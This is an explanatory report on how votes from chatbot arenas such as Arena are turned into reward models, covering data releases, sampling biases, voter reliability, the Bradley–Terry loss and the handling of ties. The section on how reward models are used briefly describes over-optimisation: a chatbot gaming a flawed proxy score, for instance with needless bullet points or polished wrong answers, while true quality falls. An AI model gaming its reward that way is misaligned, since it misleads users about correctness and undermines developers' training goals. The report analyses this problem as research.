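# Reward models trained on chatbot arena votes and their reliability as training signals

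## Chatbot arenas, reward models and the question of correctness

A chatbot arena is a public website where people type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the answer they prefer. The site's operators use the votes to rank the chatbots. The largest such site, now called Arena, started at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. Arena says its users had cast more than 82 million votes by June 2026.

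Developers can also use the votes to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number meant to reflect how good the answer is. They can then use that number to train a chatbot, so the preferences of people casually comparing answers can shape how a product used by millions responds. Voters pick the answer they prefer, but someone who asks the chatbot about a drug dose or a tax deadline also needs the answer to be correct. This report examines how far training on preference-based rewards leads to correct answers.

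### One battle, from the user's side

In Battle Mode, which Arena says is its default setting, a user types a question, and the site sends it to two models that it picks and shows their answers without naming the models. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that sets out the platform's design, that they chose not to suggest prompts so that users' prompts would be varied and resemble real use.

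After reading both answers, the user can vote for either one, for a tie or for "both are bad". If neither seems better yet, the user can send a follow-up message, read two more replies and vote later. Each comparison (a prompt, two answers and a vote) is called a battle, and a vote for one of the two answers is called a decisive vote.

The models' names appear only after the vote. Otherwise, users might vote for an answer because it came from a famous company. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count towards the rankings only if the user cast them while the models were anonymous. The site also has a Side by Side mode, in which users choose the two models by name. Arena keeps those votes for research but leaves them out of the leaderboard. Chatbots sometimes reveal their identity in conversation, so Chiang and colleagues filtered out exchanges that mentioned a model or its maker. Developers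 also enter unreleased models under codenames to see how they perform.

After a user votes, the site draws a new pair of models. Arena's help page *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, last updated on 20 November 2026, describes much the same steps that users followed in the site's first week.

Voters aren't asked to give a reason or follow a marking scheme. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over absolute scores because they saw no way to hold so many different people to one consistent rubric. Almost anyone can say which of two answers they like better, and that made voting on this scale possible. But a vote for answer A looks the same whether the user checked the arithmetic, liked the tone or gave up on answer B after two paragraphs.

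### From Chatbot Arena to Arena

Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) announced the arena in a blog post, *Chatbot Arena*, which reported about 4,700 votes on nine models after roughly a week. Vicuna, a chatbot from LMSYS, the research collective that ran the arena, ranked first. The ranking used the Elo system from chess, which predicts who will win from the gap between two players' ratings. The team later switched to the closely related Bradley–Terry model, which suits the statistics better.

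In September 2024 the project moved to its own website, lmarena.ai. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) said that the arena had outgrown the collective, which had many other projects to look after. The platform became known as LMArena. In April 2025 its founders announced that they were setting up a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025). In January 2026 the company dropped "LM" from the platform's name, saying it had outgrown the old name.

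LMArena, the arena's operator, told users in June 2025 that their preferences had "already changed how models are trained", and Arena's *How It Works* says that the company passes some user feedback to model developers. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that the company raised the money in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion. It also relays the company's account of its development from evaluating human preferences to measuring factuality and the ability of AI agents to carry out tasks. Battles still feed the leaderboards, but the company evidently thinks factuality needs to be measured in addition to preference.

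### What a reward model does

To build a reward model, a developer usually starts with a language model, which predicts the next word of a text, and adds a small layer that outputs a single number instead. For each battle, the model scores the winning and losing answers, and training adjusts it so that the winner's score comes out higher. After enough battles, the model can score answers that no person has seen. Developers need this because a training run may require scores for hundreds of thousands of new answers, and a person takes about a minute to compare two long ones.

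A reward model's score has no unit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, Lambert points out that only differences between scores matter, so adding five to every score does not change the model's predictions about which answer would win. Lambert also describes reward models as "proxy objectives". Developers want good answers but cannot measure quality directly, so they optimise the score instead.

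Developers put the stand-in to work in three main ways.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the chatbot writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle then repeats with new answers from the adjusted chatbot. Most set-ups also subtract a penalty from the score when the chatbot drifts far from its original behaviour, because the reward model's scores are least dependable on answers unlike those it was trained on.

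*Labelling pairs for DPO.* Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a chatbot on pairs of answers, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the chatbot from before training. This step uses no reward model, and a developer can train on human votes directly. But votes are scarce and often concern other companies' chatbots, so the developer may have its own chatbot write several answers to each prompt and use a reward model to select the chosen and rejected ones.

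In *best-of-K selection*, the chatbot writes K answers to the same prompt, say sixteen, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the chatbot itself. The system can do this while a user waits for a reply, or in advance to collect good examples for later training.

A flaw in the reward model does more damage under reinforcement learning than under best-of-K selection. Suppose the model scores answers slightly higher for using bullet points. Under best-of-K selection, the user sees more bulleted answers, but only ones the chatbot would sometimes have written anyway. Under reinforcement learning, the chatbot learns to use bullet points by default, and then to use more of them for as long as this raises the score. Past some point, the true quality of the answers can fall while the score keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimisation.

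### Why learn a reward at all

Some requests have checkable answers and don't need a reward model. If the prompt is a mathematics problem with a known solution, a short program can compare the chatbot's final number with the answer key. If the prompt asks for code, a program can run the code against unit tests, which each supply an input and check for the expected output. The reward is one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, regardless of politeness or formatting.

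Most requests to chatbots, such as for a cover letter, an apology to a neighbour, a holiday plan or an explanation of inflation for a ten-year-old, don't have checkable answers. Zheng and colleagues built an arena partly because prompts can be open-ended, which makes it very hard to write a program that grades the replies. Chiang and colleagues went a little further and argued that for many complex tasks a definitive answer is hard to establish and sometimes does not exist. A developer who trained only on checkable answers would have no training signal for tasks like writing a cover letter.

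Outcome reward models are a middle course. As Lambert describes them, they are trained on solutions labelled correct or incorrect, and they estimate the chance that a solution is correct. A learned reward can therefore track correctness rather than popularity, depending on what the labels record. These models also inherit a limit from their labels, which usually cover only the final answer, so a solution that makes two errors but reaches the right number counts as correct. Unit tests have a similar limit, since code can pass every test and still fail on an untested input.

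A prompt can involve both matters of taste, which votes can judge, and matters of fact, which programs can check. Explaining inflation to a child requires clear writing and correct economics, and a holiday plan includes opening hours. No program can grade the whole reply, so the developer falls back on a learned reward, which scores the facts along with the prose.

### Three things "better" can mean

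A user might ask a chatbot, "My train ticket cost £60 after a 25% discount. What was the full fare?" The answer is £80, because £60 is three quarters of the full fare. A common mistake is to add 25% to £60, which gives £75.

One possible reply is just "£80". A second has a friendly opening line, the calculation in numbered steps, the answer £75 in bold and an offer to help with other tickets. A third has no figure, but has a question about what fraction of the full fare is left after a quarter comes off.

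The person who typed the prompt is a parent helping with homework, who wants the child to do the sum and so votes for the third reply, whichever reply it is paired with. Suppose that most people who see the replies prefer the second, because it looks careful and few of them redo the sum. The first reply is the correct one. Each of the three replies is therefore the best under one sensible meaning of "better".

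Collecting thousands of votes on similar prompts reduces the influence of any one voter's priorities and moves the reward model towards what most voters prefer, though people who visit chatbot arenas may not resemble everyone who uses chatbots. The extra votes do not narrow the gap between the popular reply and the correct one. Careless votes fall on both sides and largely cancel out, but averaging does not remove an error that most voters make, and the reward model learns that error more precisely as votes accumulate.

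Chiang and colleagues ran an early check of how often votes diverge from correctness. They had graduate students at Berkeley rejudge 160 random battles in which GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, faced a weaker opponent. The students did not know which model had written which answer. They were told to check the facts with a search engine, and spent three to five minutes on each battle. Arena users agreed with the students between 73% and 83% of the time, depending on the student and the opponent. The students agreed with each other 90% of the time when the opponent was Llama-2-13B, a small model from Meta, and 79% when it was OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo.

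Chiang and colleagues attribute most disagreements between experts to prompts that have no single right answer. They estimate that users agree with experts five to ten percentage points less often than experts agree with each other, and they attribute this gap mostly to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. The gap varied widely between GPT-4-Turbo's opponents, from about 14 points against Llama-2-13B to about one point against GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts also awarded GPT-4-Turbo more wins than the users did in every comparison, which fits the idea that checking the facts exposed faults in the weaker model's answers that users had missed.

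The authors took these figures as a sign that the votes were of decent quality, which is fair for ranking chatbots. When one model is plainly stronger, its answers tend to be both more pleasant and more accurate, so a voter who judges by pleasantness will usually pick the more accurate answer anyway. Training is harder because the reward model has to compare answers that the same chatbot wrote to the same prompt. Overall ability no longer separates these answers, and they may differ only in a small calculation error and in layout. A reward model could predict votes between different chatbots very well and still judge these answers badly.

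Even high agreement between voters and experts does not establish whether answers become more correct as a reward learned from votes rises during training. They might, if voters notice errors often enough for the reward model to learn to penalise them. But the reward could also rise because of better tone and formatting while correctness stays flat, or correctness could fall because confident, polished mistakes win votes.

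## Which models, users and prompts arena votes cover

A reward model learns from the comparisons voters made. If they rarely compared answers about long contracts, or never saw an answer from a current chatbot, the model has to extrapolate from other cases. Arena keeps most of its votes private, so outside developers depend on a few public releases.

### The public releases

LMSYS published the first set of votes in July 2023, three months after the site opened. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023), part of the motive was that nobody outside Meta could use the preference data for its Llama 2 models, which had cost about $8 million by one outside estimate. The 33,000 conversations in the LMSYS dataset came from 13,000 IP addresses, according to its description, *chatbot_arena_conversations*.

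The second release was training data for a contest. LMSYS (2024) offered $100,000 in prizes for predicting which of two answers users would prefer, a task very close to building a reward model. It gave entrants more than 55,000 conversations with votes and held back 25,000 others as a hidden test set.

| Release | When users voted | Votes | Models | Prompts and answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
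| 33k | April to June 2023 | about 33,000 | 20 | yes |
| 55k | before May 2024 | 57,477 | 64 | yes |
| Battle log | April 2023 to August 2024 | 1,799,991 | 129 | no |
| 100k | June to August 2024 | 106,134 | – | yes |
| 140k | April to July 2025 | 135,634 | 53 | yes |

The exact counts for the battle log and the two newest sets come from *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), a statistical study of arena votes. Those for the 55k set come from *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026).

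The largest release is the least useful for training reward models because it leaves out the prompts and answers, which they are trained on. It is a battle log that records which two models were compared and how the user voted, which is enough to compute a leaderboard.

The other four releases add up to about 332,000 votes, or fewer if some battles appear in more than one release. Bakshi and colleagues found that 35% of votes between unrelated models in the battle log were ties. At that rate, the four releases would hold roughly 215,000 decisive votes.

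The 140k release (LMArena, 2025) has the most detailed records. It includes the full conversation, tags for categories such as mathematics and creative writing, counts of length and formatting, and each vote's position in its session. The position matters because since May 2025 users have been able to continue a conversation after voting, and the next two models both receive the winning answer from the previous round as context. About 30% of the votes come from these later rounds, and one session reached 118 votes.

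In later rounds, voters partly judge a model on how well it continues another model's text. LMArena found that Google's Gemini models won less often in later rounds, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash did better in those rounds when the earlier answer also came from a Gemini model. A developer who treats every row as a separate opinion would also give extra weight to users who vote in the most rounds. For its statistics on prompts, LMArena counted only the first vote of each session.

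### The private stock and the lag

Arena (2026) reported that its text leaderboard had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models as of 22 November 2026. The vote releases that include text total less than 4% of that number.

No release in 2026 has filled the gap. In April, Arena published the history of its leaderboards, which contains ratings but no votes or conversations. Its research page, which has posts up to 12 November, lists no newer set of text votes. In October, Arena described using five million of its private votes in training to improve image generators. Selected researchers may get access to private data under an agreement, through an Arena programme that also offers up to $50,000 per project.

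Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the November leaderboard, followed by two other Gemini 4 models, Meta's Muse Wonder and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Google, Meta and Anthropic held all the top fifteen places. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had joined only on 19 November, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026). Models from xAI, Mistral, Amazon, IBM and NVIDIA ranked lower, as did those from Chinese developers including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Xiaomi.

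None of the models at the top of the November leaderboard appears in any public vote release that includes text. The newest votes that outsiders could train on were sixteen months old by then. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, both in the 140k release, ranked 95th and 119th. Vicuna-13B, from the family that led the first leaderboard in 2023, ranked 393rd.

A reward model trained on these votes has to score answers from chatbots much stronger than those it learned from. Some of what it learned will still apply, such as marking down replies that ignore the question. What it learned about mistakes carries over less easily, because an older chatbot might get a simple sum wrong, while a current one is more likely to make an error in the middle of a long and otherwise sound argument. The public votes contain few examples of people choosing between answers like that.

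### Which models meet, and how often

Arena does not pair models evenly. Chiang and colleagues described a rule that favours pairs whose result is still uncertain. If a pair has n votes so far, and v stands for how much its results vary, the chance of drawing it is proportional to

√(v/n) − √(v/(n+1)),

which is roughly how much one more vote would narrow the margin of error. With equal v, a pair with 100 votes comes up about thirty times as often as a pair with 1,000. In a simulation, this rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the models' win rates as precisely as random pairing did with 6,800. The team also concentrated votes on models of similar strength, where the winner is hardest to call.

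Close contests are also useful for a reward model, but evenly matched chatbots can still write very differently. No arena battle compares two answers from the same chatbot, as a reward model does during training. The closest match is a battle between two versions of the same model. Bakshi and colleagues counted 2,650 pairs of models with at least 50 decisive votes in the battle log, and only 17 of them were pairs of versions. Users also called 44% of those battles ties, so these comparisons are both rare and less likely to yield a decisive vote.

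The arena's actual sampling has also departed from its published rule. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of its authors work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena, as the paper discloses. It reports the highest share of a day's battles that any single model from each developer reached: 34% for both Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a smaller company.

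These are single-day peaks from a sample of about 5,800 battles collected over three months, so they overstate the usual daily difference. The totals over the longer period are better evidence. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of the arena's data, with OpenAI and Google at about a fifth each. Eighty-three open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. These shares measure each group's exposure to prompts, and the prompts can overlap because every battle sends the same one to two models.

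The imbalance affects reward models in two ways. First, the votes mostly judge answers from a few companies' chatbots, so a developer training a small open model will score its answers with a reward model that learned largely from other styles of writing. Second, the companies whose models appear most often get the most data. A developer that serves its own model to the arena can log every prompt the model receives, while one whose model runs on a third party's servers can ask for 20% of the data involving its models, including votes. This data is useful, since Singh and colleagues found in a fine-tuning experiment that arena data considerably improved a chatbot's performance on arena-like prompts.

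Arena's stated policy allowed it to retire a model after 3,000 votes, for example if the same series had two newer models. Singh and colleagues found 47 models on the official list of retirements, but 205 that Arena had almost stopped sampling without telling their developers. Retirement affected 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source models.

Model retirement is a serious problem for a leaderboard because a retired model's rating is based on old prompts and old opponents. It matters less for a reward model, which is trained on the text of the answers rather than the names of the models. However, the reward model's training data contains very few comparisons between weak answers from 2023 and answers from 2025, because voters mostly saw the 2023 answers beside others from the same year.

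### What people ask

Chiang and colleagues found that 77% of conversations up to January 2024 were in English and 5% in Chinese, with every other language below 2%. Singh and colleagues found that the non-English share rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, but fell back to 6.2% by January 2025. In the 140k release, slightly more than half of the prompts are in English and the rest are spread over more than a hundred languages, so most languages have too few votes for a reward model to learn much about them.

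Arena prompts cover a wide range of topics. Chiang and colleagues sorted them by similarity of meaning into 600 clusters, from poetry to medical questions, the largest with only about 1% of the total. They then took 30 prompts from each of several clusters and had a language model judge GPT-4 against Llama-2-70B, a weaker chatbot from Meta. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 53.3% on film recommendations. When two models do about equally well on a prompt, a vote mostly reflects the voter's taste rather than the models' ability. Collections of votes include both prompts that separate models by ability and prompts that don't, without labeling them.

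Many arena votes are on programming prompts. Slides that Chiang and colleagues presented in 2024 put coding at 19% of 1.5 million votes. Arena (2026) places a third of its text votes in software and IT services, a category that may be broader than coding. A program could check many of these answers, and users could run the code before voting, but the fields that LMArena lists for its 140k release do not show whether anyone ran the code.

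Singh and colleagues attribute the large number of puzzles and mathematics problems to a user base that leans towards developers. They also repeat the minor observation that dozens of prompts in the 33k release are about *Star Trek* and none mentions Chaucer. A reward model for a literature tutor would have very little relevant data to learn from.

The site cut prompts off at 12,000 characters, or about 2,000 words of English, when Singh and colleagues examined it. In early 2024, prompts averaged only 95 tokens (the word fragments that language models read) and answers averaged 269. The early votes therefore provide little evidence of how people judge a summary of a long report or a change to a large body of code.

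Prompts often repeat in the raw traffic. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere's models had received between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates eliminated 20% of them on average and 26.5% in the worst month. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. If a developer splits such data at random into training and test sets, some prompts will appear in both, which will inflate the reward model's vote accuracy (the share of unseen decisive votes it predicts correctly).

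Arena removes duplicates before it publishes data, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes that the released prompts almost never recur across pairs of models. Each pair of answers therefore usually has one vote from one person. A reward model cannot learn from that vote whether nearly everyone would have agreed or the next visitor would have chosen the other answer.

The mix changed again in 2026. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) explains that since March the site has turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles, and that votes from these count towards the rankings from 12 May. Their prompts are longer and harder, with more coding, which fills part of the gap left by the early data. The new votes also brought two biases. Users favoured the answer on the left, and models did better when an earlier turn in the chat had come from the same company. Arena corrects for both when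 it calculates ratings but doesn't change the votes, so anyone who trained a reward model on them would need to make a similar adjustment.

### Who votes, and how carefully

Arena's voters are volunteers. Chiang and colleagues counted about 90,000 users behind 243,000 votes in January 2024, fewer than three votes each on average. They contrast this with a preference dataset from Anthropic, in which 143 people produced 339,000 conversations. A reward model trained on Anthropic's dataset may learn the quirks of that small group. Arena's data largely avoids this problem, but with so few votes per person, a developer can hardly tell which voters are careful.

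Little is known about who the voters are. The founders expected mostly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. Arena now reports more than ten million users a month, so the audience has probably broadened. The fields listed for the 140k release identify sessions but don't include age, country or occupation, so developers cannot reweight the votes to resemble their intended customers.

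The best-known check on voters' judgement compares it with that of Berkeley graduate students. Chiang and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge the same battles, and it agreed with users 75.6% of the time against either opponent, about as often as the students did. With 160 battles, chance can move a figure near 75% by about seven points in either direction. Seven points is most of the gap they attribute to users' mistakes, so the size of that gap is uncertain. Factual errors are presumably harder to spot in battles between two of today's leading chatbots, and we can't infer from agreement on the older battles how often voters catch them.

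Some votes are useless or harmful. Chiang and colleagues built a test for odd behaviour that calculates how unusual each of a user's votes is, given earlier votes on the same pair of models, then combines the results over many votes. They tried it on 25 users who had typed "hi" a hundred times or entered gibberish, and 25 normal users. At the stricter setting, it flagged 14 users, 13 of them correctly, but missed the other 12 bad users. Users who behave badly only some of the time are hard to catch this way.

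A few bad votes can change which model ranks first. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that reversing or deleting a handful of well-chosen votes in the 55k set was enough to do this, though random changes barely moved the ranking as a whole. The top models are so close together that a few battles can decide their order.

A reward model should be more robust to bad votes, since it is trained on tens of thousands of battles and each one has little effect. But it would be vulnerable to bad votes that follow a learnable pattern in the text. A campaign to vote for one company's chatbot could train it to favour that chatbot's phrasing. A filter for unusual voting behaviour would miss the mistakes that most honest voters share.

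### Other public arenas

Other sites also collect such votes. Some specialise in tasks such as coding, search and data analysis, while others have been general arenas like Arena. Yupp, a commercial general arena that rewarded users for their feedback, closed in 2026.

The French government runs its own chatbot arena, compar:IA, which works much like Arena but draws its users from the general French-speaking public. By 7 February 2026 it had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, and about 89% of the data was in French. Its operators publish conversations, votes and users' reactions under open licences.

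That makes compar:IA nearly as large as all of Arena's releases that include text combined. If French makes up the same share of votes as of the whole dataset, compar:IA has over 220,000 French votes. In early 2024, less than 2% of Arena's conversations were in French. compar:IA is therefore the better starting point for a reward model meant to score French answers. Researchers can also use it to test whether a reward model trained on votes from Arena's enthusiasts predicts the choices of a different group of users.

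## How a reward model is trained from arena votes

A developer has to convert votes from any arena before training a reward model on them. A battle record holds two conversations, the names of two chatbots and a click on one of four buttons, but each training example consists of a prompt, a winning answer and a losing answer.

The developer first filters the data. Chiang and colleagues removed conversations that revealed a chatbot's identity and ran Arena's early data through OpenAI's moderation service, which flagged 3% of requests as unsafe. Next, the developer deletes repeated prompts and puts near-copies together in either the training or the test data. Licensing can shrink the set further. NVIDIA used only a "commercially-friendly" part of Arena's 140k release, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025).

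Each remaining decisive vote becomes one training example, with the chatbots' names removed. Conversations with several turns fit this format badly because both chatbots received the same user messages but each saw only its own earlier replies, so the two final answers respond to different conversations. Early Arena conversations averaged 1.3 turns, which kept the problem small.

Arena votes don't record how strongly the voter preferred one response. Some annotation schemes do, and Meta used this information in training Llama 2 by requiring a wider gap in score where annotators saw a bigger difference. Lambert writes in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook, that Meta dropped the idea for Llama 3 after the gains shrank. On that evidence, leaving out the strength of preference probably does little harm.

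### From text to a single score

At each token, a language model turns the text so far into a list of a few thousand numbers, and its output layer converts that list into a probability for every possible next token. A reward model replaces the output layer with a much smaller one, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. Developers usually use the list from the last token of the answer, when the model has processed the whole text.

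The new layer's weights start out random, but the rest of the model keeps what it learned from its earlier training on text. The reward model can lower an answer's score for a wrong date only if that earlier training gave it some information about the right date and training on the votes then taught it to use that information.

The reward model scores each answer separately, although the voter saw them side by side. It takes the prompt and answer A as input and outputs a score, r(A), then does the same with the prompt and answer B to produce r(B).

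Other kinds of label allow more detailed outputs. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes reward models with five outputs, one for each quality that human annotators had rated, including correctness. Process reward models, which Lambert also covers, are trained on labels for individual steps and score every step of a solution. An arena vote is a single verdict on a whole answer, so if a long proof loses because of its ninth line, the vote doesn't identify that line.

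### The Bradley–Terry loss on one battle

The Bradley–Terry model converts the two scores into a probability that the voter picks A:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 3 points gives about 95%.

The train ticket from earlier cost £60 after a 25% discount. Reply A is friendly and neatly numbered but gives the wrong original price, £75. Reply B says only "£80", which is correct. If the half-trained reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the gap of 0.8 means it gives A a 69% chance of winning and B a 31% chance.

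The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the voter's actual choice. If the voter chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the voter chose B, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17, which is higher because the model gave B a lower probability.

Training then adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. It raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount, in proportion to the probability the model gave the wrong outcome. Surprising results therefore move the scores more than expected ones. With a step size of 0.5, chosen here to make the movement visible, the scores change as follows.

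| Vote | Loss | New r(A) | New r(B) | New chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (£75) | 0.37 | 1.36 | 0.24 | 75% |
| B (£80) | 1.17 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 53% |

Real training changes the network's weights, which changes the scores of these two answers and of others, especially similar ones. This allows a reward model to score text that nobody has voted on. It also means that a vote for the £75 reply can raise the scores of answers with numbered steps in general.

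If 100 people voted on this pair and 69 chose A, the gap in score would settle at 0.8. At that gap, the 69 votes for A would each push with a strength of 0.31 and the other 31 would each push with a strength of 0.69, so the pushes would cancel exactly. The gap therefore reflects the vote share, and here a perfectly trained reward model would rank the answer with the wrong fare first because most voters did.

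The formula doesn't refer to popularity, though. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and logistic regression works with any labels. A developer could mark the correct answer as the winner in every pair and use the same loss. Lambert points out that the result would still be a Bradley–Terry model.

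In the public releases, a pair of answers usually has only one vote, so no opposing vote limits how far the winner's score can rise above the loser's. The loss keeps falling as this gap grows, and a large network can drive it towards zero by memorising which answer won. According to Lambert, developers mostly guard against this by going through the data only once. NVIDIA, however, went through its main human-labelled dataset twice for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), and through some smaller subsets four times.

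A reward model can memorise its training data more easily when the comparisons are related. OpenAI had this problem with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, for which annotators ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking produced many overlapping pairs, and the reward model overfitted when OpenAI scattered them through the training data. OpenAI fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses. Arena's long voting sessions probably need similar care.

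### One score per chatbot, or one per answer

Arena's leaderboard uses the same formula, but it gives each chatbot a single score. The sample code in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software behind the leaderboard, loads only the two chatbots' names and the winner from the 140k release. It then estimates scores for 53 chatbots. The basic ranking doesn't use the prompts or answers.

A reward model scores a reply from its text, without the name of the chatbot that wrote it. An Arena score applies to the chatbot as a whole, so if a chatbot gets the train fare right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday, its score is the same for both replies. A reward model can score the two replies differently, so it can help to choose between answers from one chatbot, which an Arena score cannot do.

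Even with the names hidden, an answer's style can partly reveal which chatbot wrote it, because chatbots have recognisable patterns of phrasing and layout. Strong chatbots win more often, so a reward model can lower its loss by giving high scores to text that reads like a strong chatbot's. This works well for predicting arena battles but not for comparing answers from the same chatbot.

In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced a language model's output layer with one that gives 130 numbers, one per chatbot, and trained the model on up to 1.5 million Arena votes. It reads a prompt and predicts how well each chatbot would do on it, before any of them has answered. They wanted rankings for narrow uses such as SQL database queries, which make up 0.6% of Arena's prompts. A separate ranking based on SQL votes alone would have required collecting around a million votes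 across all prompts.

The prompt mattered a great deal. In predicting votes held back from training, the best version's improvement over the ordinary leaderboard was several times the leaderboard's improvement over a coin flip. Frick and colleagues also used the model to send each question to the chatbot with the highest predicted score. On LiveBench, a benchmark whose questions have objectively right answers, this method scored 59.3, higher than any single chatbot in the pool.

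Arena votes evidently contain information about correctness, at least about which chatbots are dependable on which kinds of question. But a reward model used in training has to find the mistake in an individual answer, and the LiveBench result doesn't test that.

### What to do with ties and "both bad"

The formula covers two outcomes, but Arena users can choose from four. The other two, both kinds of draw, are common. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three sets of Arena battles and found that 30–40% of votes were draws.

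The easiest way to handle tied votes is to discard them. In practice, almost everyone reduces preferences to a chosen and a rejected answer, as Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his course, and a tie has neither.

However, draws are more common on easy and objective prompts. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 Arena prompts for difficulty and subjectivity from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two chatbots' Arena ratings made almost no difference to the chance of a draw. Deleting draws therefore removes a disproportionate number of factual questions. If two chatbots both answer £80, one with just the figure and the other in numbered steps, and the voter calls it a tie, that vote is evidence that the steps added little. Training a reward model only on decisive votes leaves that evidence out.

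Tang and colleagues recommend that rating systems reconsider what draws mean, since ignoring them improved predictions of battles by an average of 0.5% to 3%, depending on the system. This is sensible for a leaderboard, where a draw on an easy question is weak evidence of which chatbot is stronger. It doesn't apply to a reward model, which scores individual answers, because a tie is direct evidence that a voter found the two answers about equally good.

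A developer can keep ties by counting each as half a win for either side. In the worked example, the loss for a tie is then the average of the two losses, (0.37 + 1.17)/2 = 0.77, and training pulls the two scores together. This is close to how the early leaderboard handled draws. But the model still has no probability for a tie, so it treats a pair that everyone calls a tie exactly like a pair that splits voters evenly.

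Tie models add that probability. The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, requires an answer to lead by some margin η before it is likely to win:

P(A wins) = σ(r(A) − r(B) − η), P(B wins) = σ(r(B) − r(A) − η),

and whatever remains is the chance of a tie. With η at 0.7, two equally good answers tie about a third of the time. In the ticket example, A's chance of winning falls from 69% to 52%, B's from 31% to 18%, and a tie gets 29%.

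Davidson's 1970 alternative makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. Unlike Rao and Kupper's version, it keeps the same odds between A and B as the Bradley–Terry model. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts both versions to DPO. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports that modelling ties also benefits reward learning, and suggests that human-labelled data with ties, which Arena's releases provide, could improve results significantly.

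A "both bad" vote means something different from a tie, but the treatments described so far don't capture the difference. Counting it as half a win for each answer trains the reward model to score the two equally, without changing their average score. Dropping it discards the only kind of vote that lets a voter reject an answer outright. On a factual question, a "both bad" vote may be the only sign in the data that two confident answers are both wrong.

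The loss is worse than it looks because only score differences between answers to the same prompt affect the predicted votes. An answer about tax and a poem can both score 1.2 without being equally good, or good at all. If a system samples sixteen answers to a medical question and all of them are wrong, a reward model trained on decisive votes will still score one of them highest, and its training hasn't set a score below which the system should reject them all.

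Frick and colleagues found a way to set such a level. They imagined a permanently bad competitor with a score of zero and gave "both bad" a probability of

1/(1 + e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))).

They applied it to the scores of chatbots, but the same formula would work for answers. With the ticket scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the chance of "both bad" is 17%. Lowering both scores by 2 raises it to 61%, although the gap between them, and therefore the ordinary Bradley–Terry prediction, stays the same. With this formula, votes for "both bad" push both scores down, so the scores begin to reflect quality as well as rank.

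In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of using "both bad" labels when ranking chatbots. Their system combines benchmark results with scores from Arena's own reward model. It labels a pair of answers "both bad" when even the better score is among the lowest 15%, and a special term in the loss then lowers the estimated chance that either chatbot can handle that prompt. On coding prompts, the system scored 0.903 at distinguishing these pairs from the rest, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing the special term lowered that score to 0.622 but barely changed accuracy on decisive pairs, which went from 77.8% to 77.1%.

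One model can therefore predict winners as well as another but be far worse at recognising when both answers fail, and a developer who checked only vote accuracy would miss the difference. The experiment differs slightly from real voting, because Li and colleagues derived their "both bad" labels from the scores of a reward model. That model was trained with the Bradley–Terry method, which does not put scores for different prompts on a common scale.

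### The 2024 Kaggle competition

LMSYS handled ties differently in a competition it ran on Kaggle, a site for data science contests, by making them an outcome to predict. Entrants trained on the 55k release and predicted three probabilities for each hidden battle: A wins, B wins or tie. "Both bad" was not a separate outcome. LMSYS hoped the contest, which closed in August 2024, would reveal what drives preferences "beyond objective correctness" and suggested that the data could be one of the best testbeds for reward modelling.

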